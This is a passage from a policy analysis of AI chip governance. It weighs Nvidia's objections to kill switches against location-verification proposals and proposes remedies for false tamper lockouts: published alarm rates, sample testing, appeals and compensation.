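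Nvidia opposes kill switches on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building one into a chip would create a permanent flaw that the owner couldn't control and hostile hackers could exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar case and adds that a shutdown could endanger lives if the chip runs medical or other critical equipment. Foreign customers' suspicions are also a commercial problem. CSIS recounts that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

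Supporters reply that location software can't switch anything off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the check would place a chip to within about 50 miles, could be added by a software update and wouldn't have access to the chip's workload. Sites without a connection could use audits or certification instead. The paper also cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

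Supporters seem to have the better case on feasibility. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that signal-based checks could work at a feasible but non-trivial cost. It treats the results of these checks as leads for physical inspectors and warns that the checks' limitations have had too little attention. CSIS estimates that the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year.

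The Action Fund overstates one point, though, when it writes that the Act forbids kill switches. The relevant clause in the July 2025 draft says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, so it does not ban such mechanisms.

More importantly, the supporters' reply doesn't apply to tamper lockouts, which do stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues' design addresses part of Nvidia's objection, because nobody could trigger the response remotely. But the owner can't disable it and may depend on a foreign authority to undo it. A government that wants tamper lockouts needs to argue for them separately, with evidence about false alarms that the location debate hasn't produced.

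### Remedies for a false lockout

Publishing false-alarm rates is the easiest remedy. The manufacturer would report device-hours, alarms, inspections and unexplained cases for each accelerator model. These figures would reveal little about the alarm limits. At 100 FIT, a year of data from the example fleet would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Operators should send their counts directly to an independent body, because a manufacturer could classify embarrassing alarms as tampering.

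**Independent testing** gives some protection before any accelerator is in service. For flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample of about one in a thousand, including whether the self-disablement mechanism triggers when it should. The testers would also have to check that it does not trigger when it shouldn't. A sample of 100 accelerators from the example fleet would cost $5.5 million if the tests destroyed them. If none raised a false alarm in a test representing five years of service, that would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 525 FIT, so the published field data would still be necessary.

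An appeal helps the individual operator if it has a deadline and the operator can see the signed log. The panel should include someone who had no part in the original decision. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same reasoning applies to judging alarms. While the appeal is open, the accelerator stays locked, but the operator should keep its licences and its other accelerators.

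Compensation gives the manufacturer a reason to reduce false alarms. Under the earlier estimates for small jobs, paying for all 88 recoverable lockouts would cost about $1 million a year, against $6.2 million if they were permanent. A manufacturer that pays could also save money by widening the alarm limits, so the duty to pay has to come with regular attack tests. Payment for a destroyed accelerator should match its current resale value. If the owner of an ageing accelerator received the price of a new one, the owner would have a reason to cause a false alarm.

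Recoverable responses help the operator most, because an appeal can restore the accelerator. Tamper evidence may be enough for agreements that only need proof of past behaviour. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures could be quicker and simpler to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. If an agreement requires automatic, permanent disablement, compensation is the only remedy for a wrongly accused owner, so the parties should agree on the amount and who pays before they switch the response on.
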